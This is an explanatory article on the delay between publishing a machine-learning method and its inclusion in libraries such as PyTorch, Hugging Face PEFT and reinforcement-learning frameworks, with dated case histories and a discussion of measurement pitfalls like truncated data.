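# How quickly algorithmic advances in machine learning spread into widely used software libraries and tools

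## The steps from a published method to a tool in use, and how the delay is measured

In machine learning, a program learns from data how to do a task instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers regularly publish new methods, which are algorithms or mathematical techniques for training these programs, running them faster or making them more accurate. A trained model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a finished product that may have been built using dozens of methods.

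Most practitioners get a method by installing a library, a package of reusable code that other people write and maintain, rather than by implementing it from the paper. A well-known library for neural networks is PyTorch, which handles arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, computes derivatives automatically and runs the calculations on graphics chips (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019). For someone who relies on such a library, a new method becomes practical when the library includes it.

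Two claims about the speed of this process need testing. One is that new methods reach software users within weeks, because code can be copied almost for free and anyone can propose an addition to an open-source library. The other is that the economy takes years to absorb a new technique, because firms have to find a use for it, train staff and rebuild systems around it. Both could be true, since they concern different stages of the process.

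### The path of one optimizer

Suppose a research group invents a new optimizer. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, over and over so that its errors shrink, and the optimizer is the rule for each adjustment. The simplest rule is

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

where the gradient measures how the error changes as the parameter changes, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. The group's rule puts a more elaborate quantity in place of the plain gradient and reaches the same accuracy with less computing.

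The group first describes its method publicly in a paper on a preprint server, a site that publishes manuscripts before any journal or conference has reviewed them. It may publish its code in a repository the same day, some weeks later, or never. *About repositories*, a help page from GitHub, the best-known code-hosting site, defines a repository as a place to store code and other files along with each file's revision history. This history is important for measuring the delay because it lets an outsider find the day a given line of code appeared. The group's code is mainly for running the experiments in the paper, and someone with a different model may have to take it apart before they can use any of it.

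Someone then turns the optimizer into a small separate package that others can install with one command. This works well in PyTorch because Paszke and colleagues designed its models, optimizers and data loaders as ordinary Python programs, and users can replace any of them with their own. In one of their examples, a single line of code chooses the optimizer, so switching to one from a separate package means installing it and editing that line. Optimizers are an easy case. A method that changes how a model generates and scores its own training data may touch many parts of a program at once, so a separate package helps less.

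The next step is to add the optimizer to the library itself. An open library keeps its official code on a main branch, and contributors work on other branches, which are parallel versions of the code. They then open a pull request, a public proposal to merge one branch into another. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the sequence: the contributor makes a copy, changes it and opens the request; other people discuss the changes line by line while automated tests run; the contributor revises; and the changes are merged once they have satisfied the reviewers and passed the required checks. The people who can accept changes are the library's maintainers. Inclusion happens when a working implementation reaches the main branch.

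*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) defines a training framework as a library that runs a whole training process and lets the user choose among methods by changing settings. (Many people use the word more loosely and call PyTorch a framework too.) The frameworks in the study do reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving scores for them. Users can switch to an included method by changing one setting, but using any other method is a separate project. Pan also treats publishing a method, releasing its code and getting it into a framework as separate steps, because an author can complete any of them without the next.

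Code on the main branch has still not reached most users, who install numbered releases, which are packaged versions of the software with notes on what has changed. For version 2.14, the PyTorch (2026) calendar required contributors to have their changes in by 7 August 2026, scheduled the release branch to be split off in the week of 10 August, and set the release for 2 September. An optimizer merged on the last possible day would appear in a release 26 days later. One that just missed the cut would take much longer. The preceding calendar from PyTorch (2026) put the cut for version 2.13 in the week of 8 June and the release on 8 July, so an optimizer merged on 15 June would miss that version and come out on 2 September, 79 days after it was merged. According to an older copy of PyTorch's release rules, additions after the cut are mainly for fixing things that have broken, not for adding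 features. The wait used to be longer, because the project released quarterly before it moved to one release every two months (PyTorch, 2026).

Even after a feature is released, cautious users may wait another version or two before adopting it if it is still unstable. PyTorch now labels each new feature stable or unstable, and version 2.11 included several unstable ones. One was a faster way of computing part of a language model, and the developers expected this feature to keep changing.

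A method may next become a default, meaning the behaviour a user gets without changing any setting. A method can have default values for its settings without being the default itself. PyTorch's manual page for Muon, an optimizer included in the library, gives default values for several settings, but the user must still call Muon by name. The manual's example also uses Muon only for parameters that form two-dimensional arrays and an older optimizer, AdamW, for the rest. By contrast, PyTorch 2.11 changed the default version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips, to CUDA 13. People who installed PyTorch in the ordinary way received CUDA 13 even if they had never heard of the change, while those who wanted CUDA 12.8 had to get it separately.

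Pan recorded where each inclusion fell between these extremes. Some methods are on by default, some turn on only when the user enables a related feature, some are options in the main code, and some are experimental code or example recipes kept separate from it. All of these count as inclusion, though an example recipe takes the user far more work than a default.

Next, users have to upgrade. Many projects stay on an old version for fear of breaking something that works, and the gap between their version and the newest is called technical lag. Finally, a business has to use the optimizer. For example, cheaper training might make a product worth building, which the firm then has to build and run. Public repositories contain almost no record of this last step, so the evidence on firms comes largely from surveys.

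### Lag, rate and use

The question of how fast methods spread can refer to inclusion lag, inclusion rate or use. The inclusion lag is the time from a method's first public description to its inclusion in a named library, or in the first of several libraries to include it. The inclusion rate is the share of published methods that at least one library in a stated set has included by a stated date. Use is the number of people who run the method. Neither the lag nor the rate measures use, which Pan distinguishes from inclusion.

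Lags can be short even when few methods are adopted. Pan found a median lag of 30 days among recent methods that had reached at least one of seven frameworks, but those frameworks had added only 2.3 per cent of the general methods in the study. Quoting the 30 days alone would give the false impression that a typical new method is available within a month.

An invented example shows how wrong that impression can be. In this example, a cohort (all the methods first published in the same period, followed for the same length of time) contains 100 methods. Libraries eventually include six of them, after 10, 20, 30, 60, 200 and 400 days, and never include the other 94. A study's results therefore depend on how long the cohort is followed.

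| Study of the invented cohort stops at | Inclusions seen | Median lag of those seen | Inclusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 45 | 3 | 20 days | 3% |
| Day 180 | 4 | 25 days | 4% |
| Day 400 | 6 | 45 days | 6% |

The study that stops at day 180 reports a median lag of 25 days, which is correct for the four methods added to the libraries by then. But on day 25 the libraries contain only two of the 100 methods. The median leaves out the two methods added after day 180, which would have raised it to 45 days, and the 94 that are never added. The whole cohort has no median lag, because more than half of its methods are never added.

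Let *p* be the share of methods that libraries ever include, and let *G(t)* be the share of those methods included by day *t*. The share of all methods available in libraries on day *t* is then *p* × *G(t)*. In the example, *p* is 0.06 and *G(180)* is four sixths, which gives 4 per cent. The median lag depends on *G* but not on *p*, and a study that stops early also misestimates *G*.

Stopping early can even create a false trend. If a researcher looks back on a single date at two cohorts exactly like the one above, one published 400 days ago and the other 45 days ago, the older shows a median lag of 45 days and the newer a median of 20. Libraries appear to have more than doubled their speed, but the only difference is that the newer cohort has had less time for slow inclusions to happen. This is a real danger in a field where the number of papers grows every quarter, because recent methods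 make up much of any sample.

Political scientists have met the same difficulty in studying how laws spread among the American states. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, point to a well-known study of state lotteries whose data ended in 1986, when 27 states had lotteries; by 2013, 44 did. They report that early studies sometimes rest on only 8 to 12 adoptions out of a possible 50, and that a few more can change the results sharply. For example, an early analysis found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, but the pattern disappeared when Mallinson and a co-author repeated the work with more years of data. They also cite earlier work on "pro-innovation bias", the distortion that arises because researchers mostly study policies that many states went on to adopt. The parallel with software is imperfect,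 since there are always 50 states while the supply of methods keeps growing, but if anything this makes the problem worse for software.

Such data can be incomplete in two ways. They are right-censored when the researcher knows which cases had not yet had an outcome when observation ended. They are right-truncated when those cases are missing from the data, as in a list made up only of methods that libraries already contain. Truncation is more likely to mislead. *Tricked by Truncation*, a study of how customers take up new products, found that ignoring it can make researchers see social contagion, one customer copying another, where there is none. Of the four remedies tested, only a corrected formula for the likelihood of the data guarded against such errors. A researcher using a list of included methods could likewise conclude that libraries copy one another when the pattern comes from how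 the list was compiled.

The first protection is to include everything published, even the failures, and to follow each cohort for the same number of days. Pan did this with a 180-day window. Equal windows make cohorts comparable but still miss late arrivals. In the invented example, the 180-day rate is 4 per cent and the final rate is 6 per cent. Another tool is a cure model. Ordinary models of waiting times assume that the event will eventually happen in every case. Mallinson and Jansa explain that a cure model drops this assumption and estimates the chance that the event will never happen in a given case, which amounts to estimating *p* alongside *G*.

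The inclusion rate counts all papers equally, whatever their importance, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that good ideas are being overlooked. Many methods duplicate one another, and some do not work. Pan cites re-evaluations in two other areas of machine learning, recommendation systems and metric learning, in which many reported improvements disappeared under careful comparison. If the six included methods in the example were the only ones worth having, a rate of 6 per cent would not be a problem.

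### Where the clock starts and stops

A lag is measured between two dates, and each can be chosen in more than one way. Suppose the invented research group describes its optimizer in a blog post on 1 February, posts the preprint on 1 March and presents the paper at a conference on 1 December, and that a library merges the code on 20 March. The lag is 47 days from the blog post, 19 days from the preprint and minus 256 days from the conference. The first public description is the sensible starting point for a study of how ideas spread, because anyone could have started implementing the method from that day. Pan counts from the first version of the preprint, or from the post when the source is a blog.

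Even then, some lags are negative. In one of Pan's cases, the code reached a framework 55 days before the preprint appeared. This can happen when an author contributes the code while still writing the paper. Such a case is little evidence of how long outsiders take to adopt a published idea, and it lowers the median.

The stopping date can also be hard to determine. Some projects develop their code in private and publish it in large batches, so the public history shows only the latest date a method could have been added. Pan treats those dates as upper bounds and leaves them out of the median. According to GitHub's *About releases*, each release is based on a tag, which marks a specific point in the repository's history, and the two can have different dates. Projects also don't always take the steps in the expected order. *Bridging the Language Gap* (2022) found that 58 of 134 popular machine-learning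 libraries published their first package before creating the first tag in their repository.

These choices affect both claims about speed. A figure in weeks usually measures the time from a preprint to a merge into the main branch, and covers only the methods that were merged. A figure in years usually comes from asking firms whether they use AI at all, so it measures adoption of a whole technology rather than a single method such as an optimizer. The two figures therefore differ partly because of a real delay and partly because they measure different things.

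## Dated histories of five methods

A preprint and a library's release notes are enough to date the spread of a single method, often to the day. Five well-known methods and their later variants took between 16 days and about 39 years to go from first public description to inclusion in a widely used tool. Most of these intervals end at a numbered release, so they are somewhat longer than the inclusion lag, which ends when the method is merged into the main branch.

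### FlashAttention

Most language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores them against one another to determine how much information passes between them. The full table of scores for a text of 8,192 tokens has about 67 million entries, and a model computes many such tables in every layer. Older code wrote each table to the graphics chip's main memory and then read it back, which could take longer than the arithmetic.

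Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided this by working on blocks of tokens small enough for the chip's tiny but much faster on-chip memory. The obstacle is that a token's output is a weighted average over all the tokens it attends to, and nobody can compute the weights until every score is in. If *s* is the score for a token and *v* is the information that the token carries, then

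output = (sum of eˢ × *v*) ÷ (sum of eˢ)

A program can build up both sums one block at a time. Suppose the first block holds two tokens, with eˢ equal to 1 and 3 and *v* equal to 10 and 20. The running sums are 70 and 4. The next block holds one token, with eˢ equal to 4 and *v* equal to 5, which brings the sums to 90 and 8 and the output to 11.25. The full table gives the same answer, but here the program can throw away each block's scores before loading the next. (The real code also rescales the sums as it goes, so that the exponentials don't grow too large for the chip to represent.)

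Dao, Fu and colleagues posted the FlashAttention paper in May 2022 and released code with it. They reported training GPT-2, a small language model, up to three times as fast. Within about six months, the repository's adoption page listed PyTorch's built-in transformer module as using FlashAttention. This helped only people who used that module, and many researchers write their own transformers. PyTorch 2.0, released in March 2023, added a general attention function that chooses among FlashAttention, another memory-saving method and a plain implementation, depending on the hardware and the inputs. People who call this function can get FlashAttention without having heard of it, but models whose code still computes attention by hand don't benefit.

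Users had little reason to doubt FlashAttention, because its output matches that of ordinary attention apart from rounding. They can switch it on in a finished model and check the result within hours. Adapting it to new chips has taken longer. Dao published FlashAttention-2 in July 2023, with tests on Nvidia's A100 chip that showed roughly double the speed of the original, and PyTorch 2.2 included it in January 2024. On the newer H100, it reached only about 35 per cent of the chip's maximum speed. FlashAttention-3, written for the H100's Hopper generation, raised that to as much as 75 per cent, but it came out in July 2024, nearly two years after Nvidia began shipping the chip. A fourth version targets the next generation, Blackwell.

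Support for other kinds of processor came later still. The release notes for PyTorch 2.9, from October 2025, list as new a feature that lets FlashAttention on CPUs handle grouped-query attention, a common memory-saving design. The date when PyTorch "included FlashAttention" therefore depends on the user's chip.

### AdamW

AdamW changes one term in an older optimizer, Adam, and it took 21 months to get into PyTorch.

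For every parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient (*m*) and of its square (*v*). It moves the parameter by the learning rate times *m*/√*v*, so parameters with consistently large gradients don't take correspondingly large steps. Practitioners usually combine an optimizer with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step and tends to help a model on data it has not seen. Programmers customarily implemented weight decay by adding λ*w* to the gradient, where *w* is the parameter and λ is the decay strength. This works for plain gradient descent, but Adam also divides the added term by √*v*, so the parameters with the largest gradients shrink least.

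Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Fixing Weight Decay Regularization in Adam*, took the decay out of the gradient and applied it separately. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, give the resulting rule, in which η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero:

new *w* = *w* − η × *m*/(√*v* + ε) − η × λ × *w*

If two parameters both equal 1, with η at 0.001, λ at 0.1, and √*v* at 0.1 for the first parameter and 10 for the second, the decay in Adam with L2 regularization shrinks the first by about 0.001 and the second by about 0.00001, an unintended hundredfold difference. AdamW shrinks both by 0.0001.

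Loshchilov and Hutter posted their preprint in November 2017, and PyTorch included AdamW in version 1.2, in August 2019. Programming effort can't explain the delay, since the change takes only a line or two of code. Gugger and Howard wrote in July 2018 that AdamW was already working in fastai, a library built on top of PyTorch. Google's code for BERT, a language model that many researchers adopted after October 2018, contained its own optimizer with the corrected weight decay. AdamW was therefore available well before PyTorch included it, and measuring the lag only by PyTorch's release leaves out people who used it earlier.

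Doubt about the method is a more plausible explanation for the delay. The paper appeared at a major conference in May 2019, three months before PyTorch 1.2, under the new title *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. Maintainers may have been waiting for peer review or for enough BERT users to ask, or they may have been busy with other work. The dates are consistent with all three. In 2025, Wen and colleagues described AdamW as long dominant in language-model training, so the 21-month delay did not mean the method was marginal.

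### Muon

Muon came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest's repository, *modded-nanogpt*, sets a target loss of 3.28 on a collection of web pages, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. According to the repository's table of records, Muon was introduced on 4 October 2024 and cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. An improved version cut it to 22.3 minutes a week later.

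The parameters of a typical layer form a matrix, and so do the changes that an optimizer makes to them at each step. If the update matrix stretches its inputs much more in a few directions than in the rest, it changes the layer's behaviour mostly along those few. Muon averages recent gradients and then orthogonalizes the result, which keeps the directions but makes the amounts of stretch equal. Any matrix *M* can be written as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ holds the amounts of stretch (the singular values), and Muon uses approximately *UV*ᵀ instead.

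A set of study notes titled *Muon* has a small example, a matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Plain gradient descent would move ten times as far in one direction as in the other, whereas the orthogonalized update moves equally far in both. Computing *U* and *V* outright is too slow to do at every step, so Muon divides the matrix by its overall size to get *X* and then repeats a formula five times:

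new *X* = 3.4445 *X* − 4.7750 (*XX*ᵀ)*X* + 2.0315 (*XX*ᵀ)²*X*

In the example, the division turns the singular values 10 and 1 into 0.995 and 0.0995. One round of the formula makes them 0.70 and 0.34, and after five rounds they are 0.70 and 0.71. They need to be close to equal, but not exactly 1. The formula uses only matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do very quickly. In *Muon optimizer*, the repository for his separate package, Jordan claims that the method improves sample efficiency by more than 30 per cent, meaning that a model learns more from the same amount of training data, and adds less than 3 per cent to the running time.

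Jordan described Muon in a social-media thread and a write-up on his website rather than in a preprint. In February 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, who had adapted Muon for larger models, released a preprint. The lag to PyTorch is about eight months if measured from that preprint, instead of just over twelve.

Proposals to add Muon to libraries came early. On 2 November 2024, 29 days after the record, leloykun (2024), in *Add Muon Optimizer to contrib*, offered an implementation to Optax, an optimizer library for JAX, Google's counterpart to PyTorch. The maintainers of torchtune, a PyTorch library for fine-tuning, posted a request for someone to contribute one. DeepSpeed, a library for training across many chips, took more work. In *Enabling Muon Optimizer in DeepSpeed*, pengdurice and PKUWZP wrote that, despite an earlier attempt, Muon still needed substantial effort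 to become fully compatible. One difficulty is that orthogonalization needs the whole matrix, whereas AdamW treats each parameter separately, so each chip can update whatever slice of a matrix it holds.

PyTorch added Muon in version 2.9 and gave it one line in the very long release notes. *Advancing PyTorch Performance on Arm* (Bhat, 2025) described that release as new on 15 October 2025, 376 days after the speed record.

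#### What PyTorch included

The code that reached PyTorch let users choose how the size of a step depends on the shape of the matrix, since Jordan and Moonshot had used different rules. For a matrix with *A* rows and *B* columns, PyTorch's *Muon* manual page gives Jordan's multiplier as the square root of *A*/*B*, or 1 if that is larger, and Moonshot's as 0.2 times the square root of whichever of *A* and *B* is larger. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, the multipliers are 1 and 6.4, so the same learning rate produces steps 6.4 times as long under Moonshot's rule. Moonshot's researchers designed their rule so that people could reuse settings already tuned for AdamW. PyTorch later added a third rule, the square root of *A*/*B* with no lower limit, but Jordan's remains the default.

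A newer version of the PyTorch manual advises using AdamW for embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, but the sample code directly below that advice assigns every two-dimensional array to Muon, including embedding tables. A beginner could easily copy the code into a language model without realizing that it contradicts the advice. Jordan's own instructions explicitly specify AdamW for the embeddings and the output layer.

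#### Evidence at the time of inclusion

Researchers were still arguing about how much Muon helps when PyTorch added it in October 2025. A month earlier, Wen and colleagues had published a comparison of AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. They suspected that inventors of new optimizers had compared them with badly tuned versions of AdamW, and found that adjusting only the learning rate in one widely copied recipe could make AdamW up to twice as fast. They tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until nothing improved. They measured an optimizer's speed-up as the amount of training text AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount that optimizer needed.

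No alternative beat AdamW by more than about 1.4 times, though several inventors had claimed a factor of 2. Muon's advantage shrank from about 1.4 times on the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size Muon no longer produced a better model, averaging 66.98 over ten standard tests compared with 67.15 for AdamW. A curve that Wen and colleagues fitted to their results predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. That is almost six times the size of the largest model they trained, so the prediction deserves less weight than the measurements.

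By contrast, according to the same study notes, Moonshot's researchers used Muon to train a model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, and estimated that Muon needed about half as much computing as AdamW. Moonshot then used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. That successful run shows that Muon can work at scale, but measuring how much computing it saved would require training the same model with AdamW.

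The settings may explain much of the conflict. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) was published two months after PyTorch 2.9. The researchers found that Muon kept an advantage of nearly 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters if the learning rate and weight decay were scaled correctly with model size. With the wrong scaling, the advantage vanished quickly. They explain that loss falls very slowly as computing grows, so a 2 per cent difference in loss can correspond to a 40 per cent difference in computing, and a slightly poor setting can hide the whole benefit of an optimizer.

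Qiu and colleagues recommend scaling Muon by the square root of *A*/*B*, a rule PyTorch later added to its options. Jordan's rule gives the same result except when a matrix has more columns than rows. They call Moonshot's approach incorrect for carrying a learning rate from narrow models to wide ones. PyTorch had included Muon before anyone had established which version a user with a large model should run.

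Researchers disagree about why Muon works. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) found that updates with random or inverted singular values do just as well as updates with equal ones. They argue that Muon succeeds because it guarantees a good step size, and that the geometry that inspired it matters much less. If they are right, a simpler optimizer might eventually replace Muon.

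Muon's inclusion in PyTorch is poor evidence that experts had accepted it, and a forecaster who assumed in October 2025 that every new PyTorch user would get a 1.4-fold saving would have been guessing. This doesn't make its inclusion a mistake, because Muon is optional and users who get poor results can go back to AdamW.

### LoRA and QLoRA

To fine-tune a model is to continue training it on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's support conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every parameter, and the optimizer has to store extra numbers for each one, so it can need several times the memory that running the model does. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft (2021), in *LoRA*, left the original matrix *W* alone and trained only a correction to it, in the form of two thin matrices multiplied together:

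adapted matrix = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16,777,216 parameters. With a rank of 8, *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and together they hold 65,536 parameters, or 1/256 as many. *BA* can then alter the layer's behaviour in at most eight independent directions, but Hu, Shen and colleagues found that such a small correction was often enough. After training, the user can add *BA* to *W*, and the model runs as fast as before.

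The LoRA paper appeared in June 2021, and its small companion package, loralib, came out the same year. Hugging Face, the company behind the most popular library of open language models, announced its PEFT library for parameter-efficient fine-tuning on 10 February 2023, 20 months after the paper. LoRA was among the first methods included. The lag would be shorter if measured to LoRA's arrival in AdapterHub, an academic project that added it to its own extension of Hugging Face's software in 2022.

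LoRA saves little that matters on a small model, and in 2021 the models big enough to need it were mostly private, GPT-3 above all. Libraries would have had more reason to adopt LoRA once companies released large open-weight models, which anyone can download. PEFT came out two weeks before Meta announced the best-known of these, LLaMA, on 24 February 2023, so LLaMA can't explain why PEFT appeared when it did. It probably explains much of PEFT's later popularity, since hobbyists were using the two together by March.

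Earlier models fit the demand explanation better. Meta released OPT in May 2022, with versions of up to 66 billion parameters that anyone could download, and a large research collaboration organized by Hugging Face released BLOOM, with 176 billion, that July. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, followed in August, and by the end of the year hobbyists were using LoRA to train it on new subjects and styles. Hugging Face added LoRA to its image-generation library in January 2023, a few weeks before PEFT came out. This order of events is consistent with a general version of the demand explanation but doesn't prove it, since GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, came out in the same month as the LoRA paper and no similar rush followed. Perhaps GPT-J was too small, or too few people were interested before image generators and ChatGPT attracted them.

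QLoRA went from preprint to library release in about two weeks. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) stored the frozen matrix *W* in 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 and trained a LoRA correction on top of it. For a model with 65 billion parameters, this cuts storage for the frozen part from 130 gigabytes to about 33, and they fine-tuned a model of that size on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card. Their preprint is dated 23 May 2023, and Hugging Face announced support the next day. Version 4.30 of its Transformers library made the 4-bit code available to ordinary users on 8 June.

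The gap was only 16 days in large part because of earlier work. PEFT already gave users a way to attach corrections to a model. Dettmers also maintained bitsandbytes, the library that does the low-precision arithmetic, and he and Pagnoni helped write Hugging Face's announcement. Work on the integration must have started well before the preprint appeared. A method whose inventors lacked such connections could not have been adopted this quickly, however useful it was.

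### Cutting planes

The longest delay is from outside machine learning, in integer programming. Integer programming means finding the best whole-number quantities that satisfy a set of constraints, such as how many trucks to send from each depot. Programs called solvers first allow fractions, which makes the problem much easier, and then search for a whole-number solution.

Suppose we want *x* + *y* to be as large as possible, where *x* and *y* are whole numbers, zero or more, and 2*x* + 2*y* is at most 3. If fractions were allowed, the best total would be 1.5, for example with *x* = 1.5 and *y* = 0. A solver could branch, which means splitting the problem into one case where *x* is at most 1 and another where *x* is at least 2. The second case is impossible, but the first still allows *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.5, so the solver has to split again. It is quicker to add a new constraint, called a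 cut. Dividing the original constraint by 2 gives *x* + *y* ≤ 1.5, and since two whole numbers always add up to a whole number, *x* + *y* ≤ 1. This cut rules out both fractional answers above and keeps every whole-number one. Practical problems may have thousands of variables, and the number of cases can double with each split, so a good cut can save a lot of work.

Ralph Gomory published a systematic way of generating cuts in 1958. In 1960 he extended it to problems that mix whole-number and fractional quantities, the kind businesses mostly have. Commercial solvers made almost no use of his cuts for decades. CPLEX, a leading solver, made them a standard part of its method in 1999, in version 6.5.

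For most of that time specialists believed that the cuts didn't work. Programs tested in the 1960s added them one at a time and made slow progress, and rounding errors built up until the answers were unreliable. Balas, Ceria and colleagues (1996) overturned this view in *Gomory Cuts Revisited* by adding many cuts at once and combining them with branching. Other people had also made the underlying software faster and more accurate by then, so the same cuts caused fewer problems.

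In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012), Bixby reported running successive versions of CPLEX, from 1991 to 2007, on 1,892 problems. He used the same hardware throughout, so the differences in speed come from the software. Version 6.5 was about ten times as fast as the version before it, the largest single jump in the series, and the versions together multiplied the speed by more than 29,000. Bixby attributed the jump at version 6.5 to a deliberate effort to go back through decades of unused theory.

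Gomory's cuts account for only part of the tenfold gain, since version 6.5 also introduced other techniques. An earlier study by Bixby and colleagues (2004), *Mixed-Integer Programming: A Progress Report*, separated the contributions by switching off features in a later version, CPLEX 8. With all cuts switched off, the solver took about 54 times as long on a set of difficult problems. With only Gomory's cuts switched off, it took about 2.5 times as long, a larger slowdown than for any other single type. This figure is much smaller than 54 because different cuts can partly substitute for one another. Bixby had helped build CPLEX, but he was comparing it with its own past versions, so he had less to gain from a flattering result than a vendor who tests against competitors.

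### Comparing the delays

| Method and destination | First public | Reached users | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention, PyTorch's transformer module | May 2022 | By about November 2022 | 6 or less |
| FlashAttention, PyTorch 2.0 attention function | May 2022 | March 2023 | 10 |
| FlashAttention-2, PyTorch 2.2 | July 2023 | January 2024 | 6 |
| AdamW, PyTorch 1.2 | November 2017 | August 2019 | 21 |
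| Muon, PyTorch 2.9 | October 2024 | October 2025 | 12 |
| LoRA, Hugging Face PEFT | June 2021 | February 2023 | 20 |
| QLoRA, Hugging Face Transformers 4.30 | May 2023 | June 2023 | 0.5 |
| Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, CPLEX 6.5 | 1960 | 1999 | About 470 |

The difficulty of programming a method is a poor guide to how quickly libraries adopt it. AdamW needed only a line or two of code but took 21 months to reach PyTorch, while FlashAttention needed expert code for a particular chip and was there within six. FlashAttention was faster, which anyone could confirm by timing it. Finding out whether AdamW or Muon is better requires training models several times with different settings, and the answer may still be wrong if the settings are poor. This problem delayed Gomory's cuts the most, because the early tests were done in good faith but gave poor results.

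Doubt about a method doesn't always delay its adoption, though. PyTorch added Muon during a dispute, after a lag about nine months shorter than AdamW's. The contest may have helped, since rivals could enter a better-tuned AdamW at any time to try to beat Muon. Policies also vary between libraries. The rules of scikit-learn, for instance, require a waiting period.

Demand explains the spread of LoRA better than that of the other methods, because training time was already expensive when AdamW, FlashAttention and Muon appeared, and firms had wanted faster integer programming since the 1960s. The interface mattered for FlashAttention, which reached far more people once users could select it through a single function, and for QLoRA, which could use PEFT's existing interface. Muon's interface is still a problem because users have to sort their parameters into two groups and choose a scaling rule.

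The median of the eight rows is 11 months, but it is not a reliable estimate of the typical delay. The table includes these methods because they are famous, and they are famous largely because libraries included them. Three of the rows cover one method and its successor, and the endpoints range from an optional class in a library to the standard behaviour of a commercial product. Most importantly, the table leaves out methods that failed to spread, as does Pan's 30-day median for reinforcement-learning methods. In a list they call incomplete, Wen and colleagues name ten recent optimizers whose inventors claimed to beat AdamW by factors of 1.4 to 3, while the release notes for PyTorch 2.9 list one new optimizer.

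## A count of reinforcement-learning methods in seven training frameworks

To find out what share of all methods reach a framework, Pan searched the frameworks' code for each method in the published papers on reinforcement learning for language models. The results are in a technical report dated 20 October 2026.

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Reinforcement learning usually comes later, in a stage called post-training. The model writes several answers to the same problem, such as a maths question, and a program or another model scores each one. Training makes the tokens in the better answers more likely and those in the worse answers less likely, then repeats with new problems. Developers use this to teach models to reason at length and to carry out tasks with many steps. They also devote a lot of computing to it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues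 (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) on this stage for its R1-Zero model, and that the computing OpenAI used for it grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

### Counting the papers and searching the code

Pan collected the records of 139,135 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 and kept the 6,939 whose titles or abstracts mention both language models and reinforcement learning. Each paper got one of seven labels, based on its title and abstract. A paper counted as a general method if its main contribution was a new or changed part of the training process, presented as useful for language models in general. This excluded, for example, a technique in a paper about teaching models to find buttons on a screen. In total, 1,598 papers counted as general methods.

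The seven frameworks are verl, TRL, OpenRLHF, NeMo-RL, ROLL, slime and AReaL. ByteDance maintains verl, Hugging Face maintains TRL, Nvidia maintains NeMo-RL and Alibaba maintains ROLL. All seven specialize in reinforcement learning, offer several algorithms, develop their code in public and have at least 2,000 stars (roughly, user bookmarks) on GitHub. Pan wrote a program that reads the places where each framework lists its algorithms, and ran it on every commit (a saved change to the code) in the main branch. The frameworks sometimes use different names for the same setting, such as "clip_ratio_high" in verl and "epsilon_high" in TRL, so every name had to be matched by hand to an entry in a catalogue of 65 methods.

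This search misses methods that appear under an unexpected name or change existing code without adding an option. Pan therefore also searched each framework's whole history for the papers' identification numbers. Files in the frameworks cite 51 general methods, including all 28 that the program had already found. Nine of the other 23 were cited next to a working implementation, which brought the number of included methods to 37. The rest were cited in places such as news items and reference lists. The second search raised the count by about a third, which suggests that both searches missed some implementations without a citation, so 37 is a minimum.

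Errors in the labels would change the number of published methods, and Pan tested for them in several ways:

- Thirty papers whose methods the frameworks were known to include went into the early batches unmarked, and the labelling recognized 29 of them as methods.
- Of 140 papers labelled twice, 129 got the same label both times.
- A manual review of 200 papers agreed with the labels on 188 about whether the paper was a general method, and implied a corrected total of about 1,590.

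The abstracts of technical reports on new models often omit changes to the training that the body describes. Pan read 70 of these reports in full and estimated that counting every such change would add at most 13 per cent to the number of methods.

None of this changes the result much. The inclusion rate is 2.3 per cent as reported, 2.1 per cent with the extra methods from model reports, and 2.4 per cent with four more frameworks that met the same criteria. Pan is the report's only author and this is its first version, so other researchers have had little time to find mistakes. But the data and code are public, and recomputing the median lag and quarterly counts from the dates printed in the catalogue gives the reported values.

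### Thirty-seven methods out of 1,598

Of the 37 included methods, only seven are in three or more frameworks: DAPO, Dr. GRPO, GSPO, REINFORCE++, rollout routing replay, SAPO and GDPO. DAPO is the only method that is an unconditional default in any framework. Since August 2025, TRL has averaged its training signal over tokens, as in DAPO, unless the user chooses otherwise.

Because the count is by paper, a method counted as "included" may be only partly included. DAPO, for example, consists of five changes, and Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, the part of TRL's manual that matches papers to settings, marks one of them, dynamic sampling, as unsupported. Dynamic sampling discards problems whose answers all got the same score, since the model can learn nothing from comparing them. A TRL user who wants DAPO exactly as published has to write that part.

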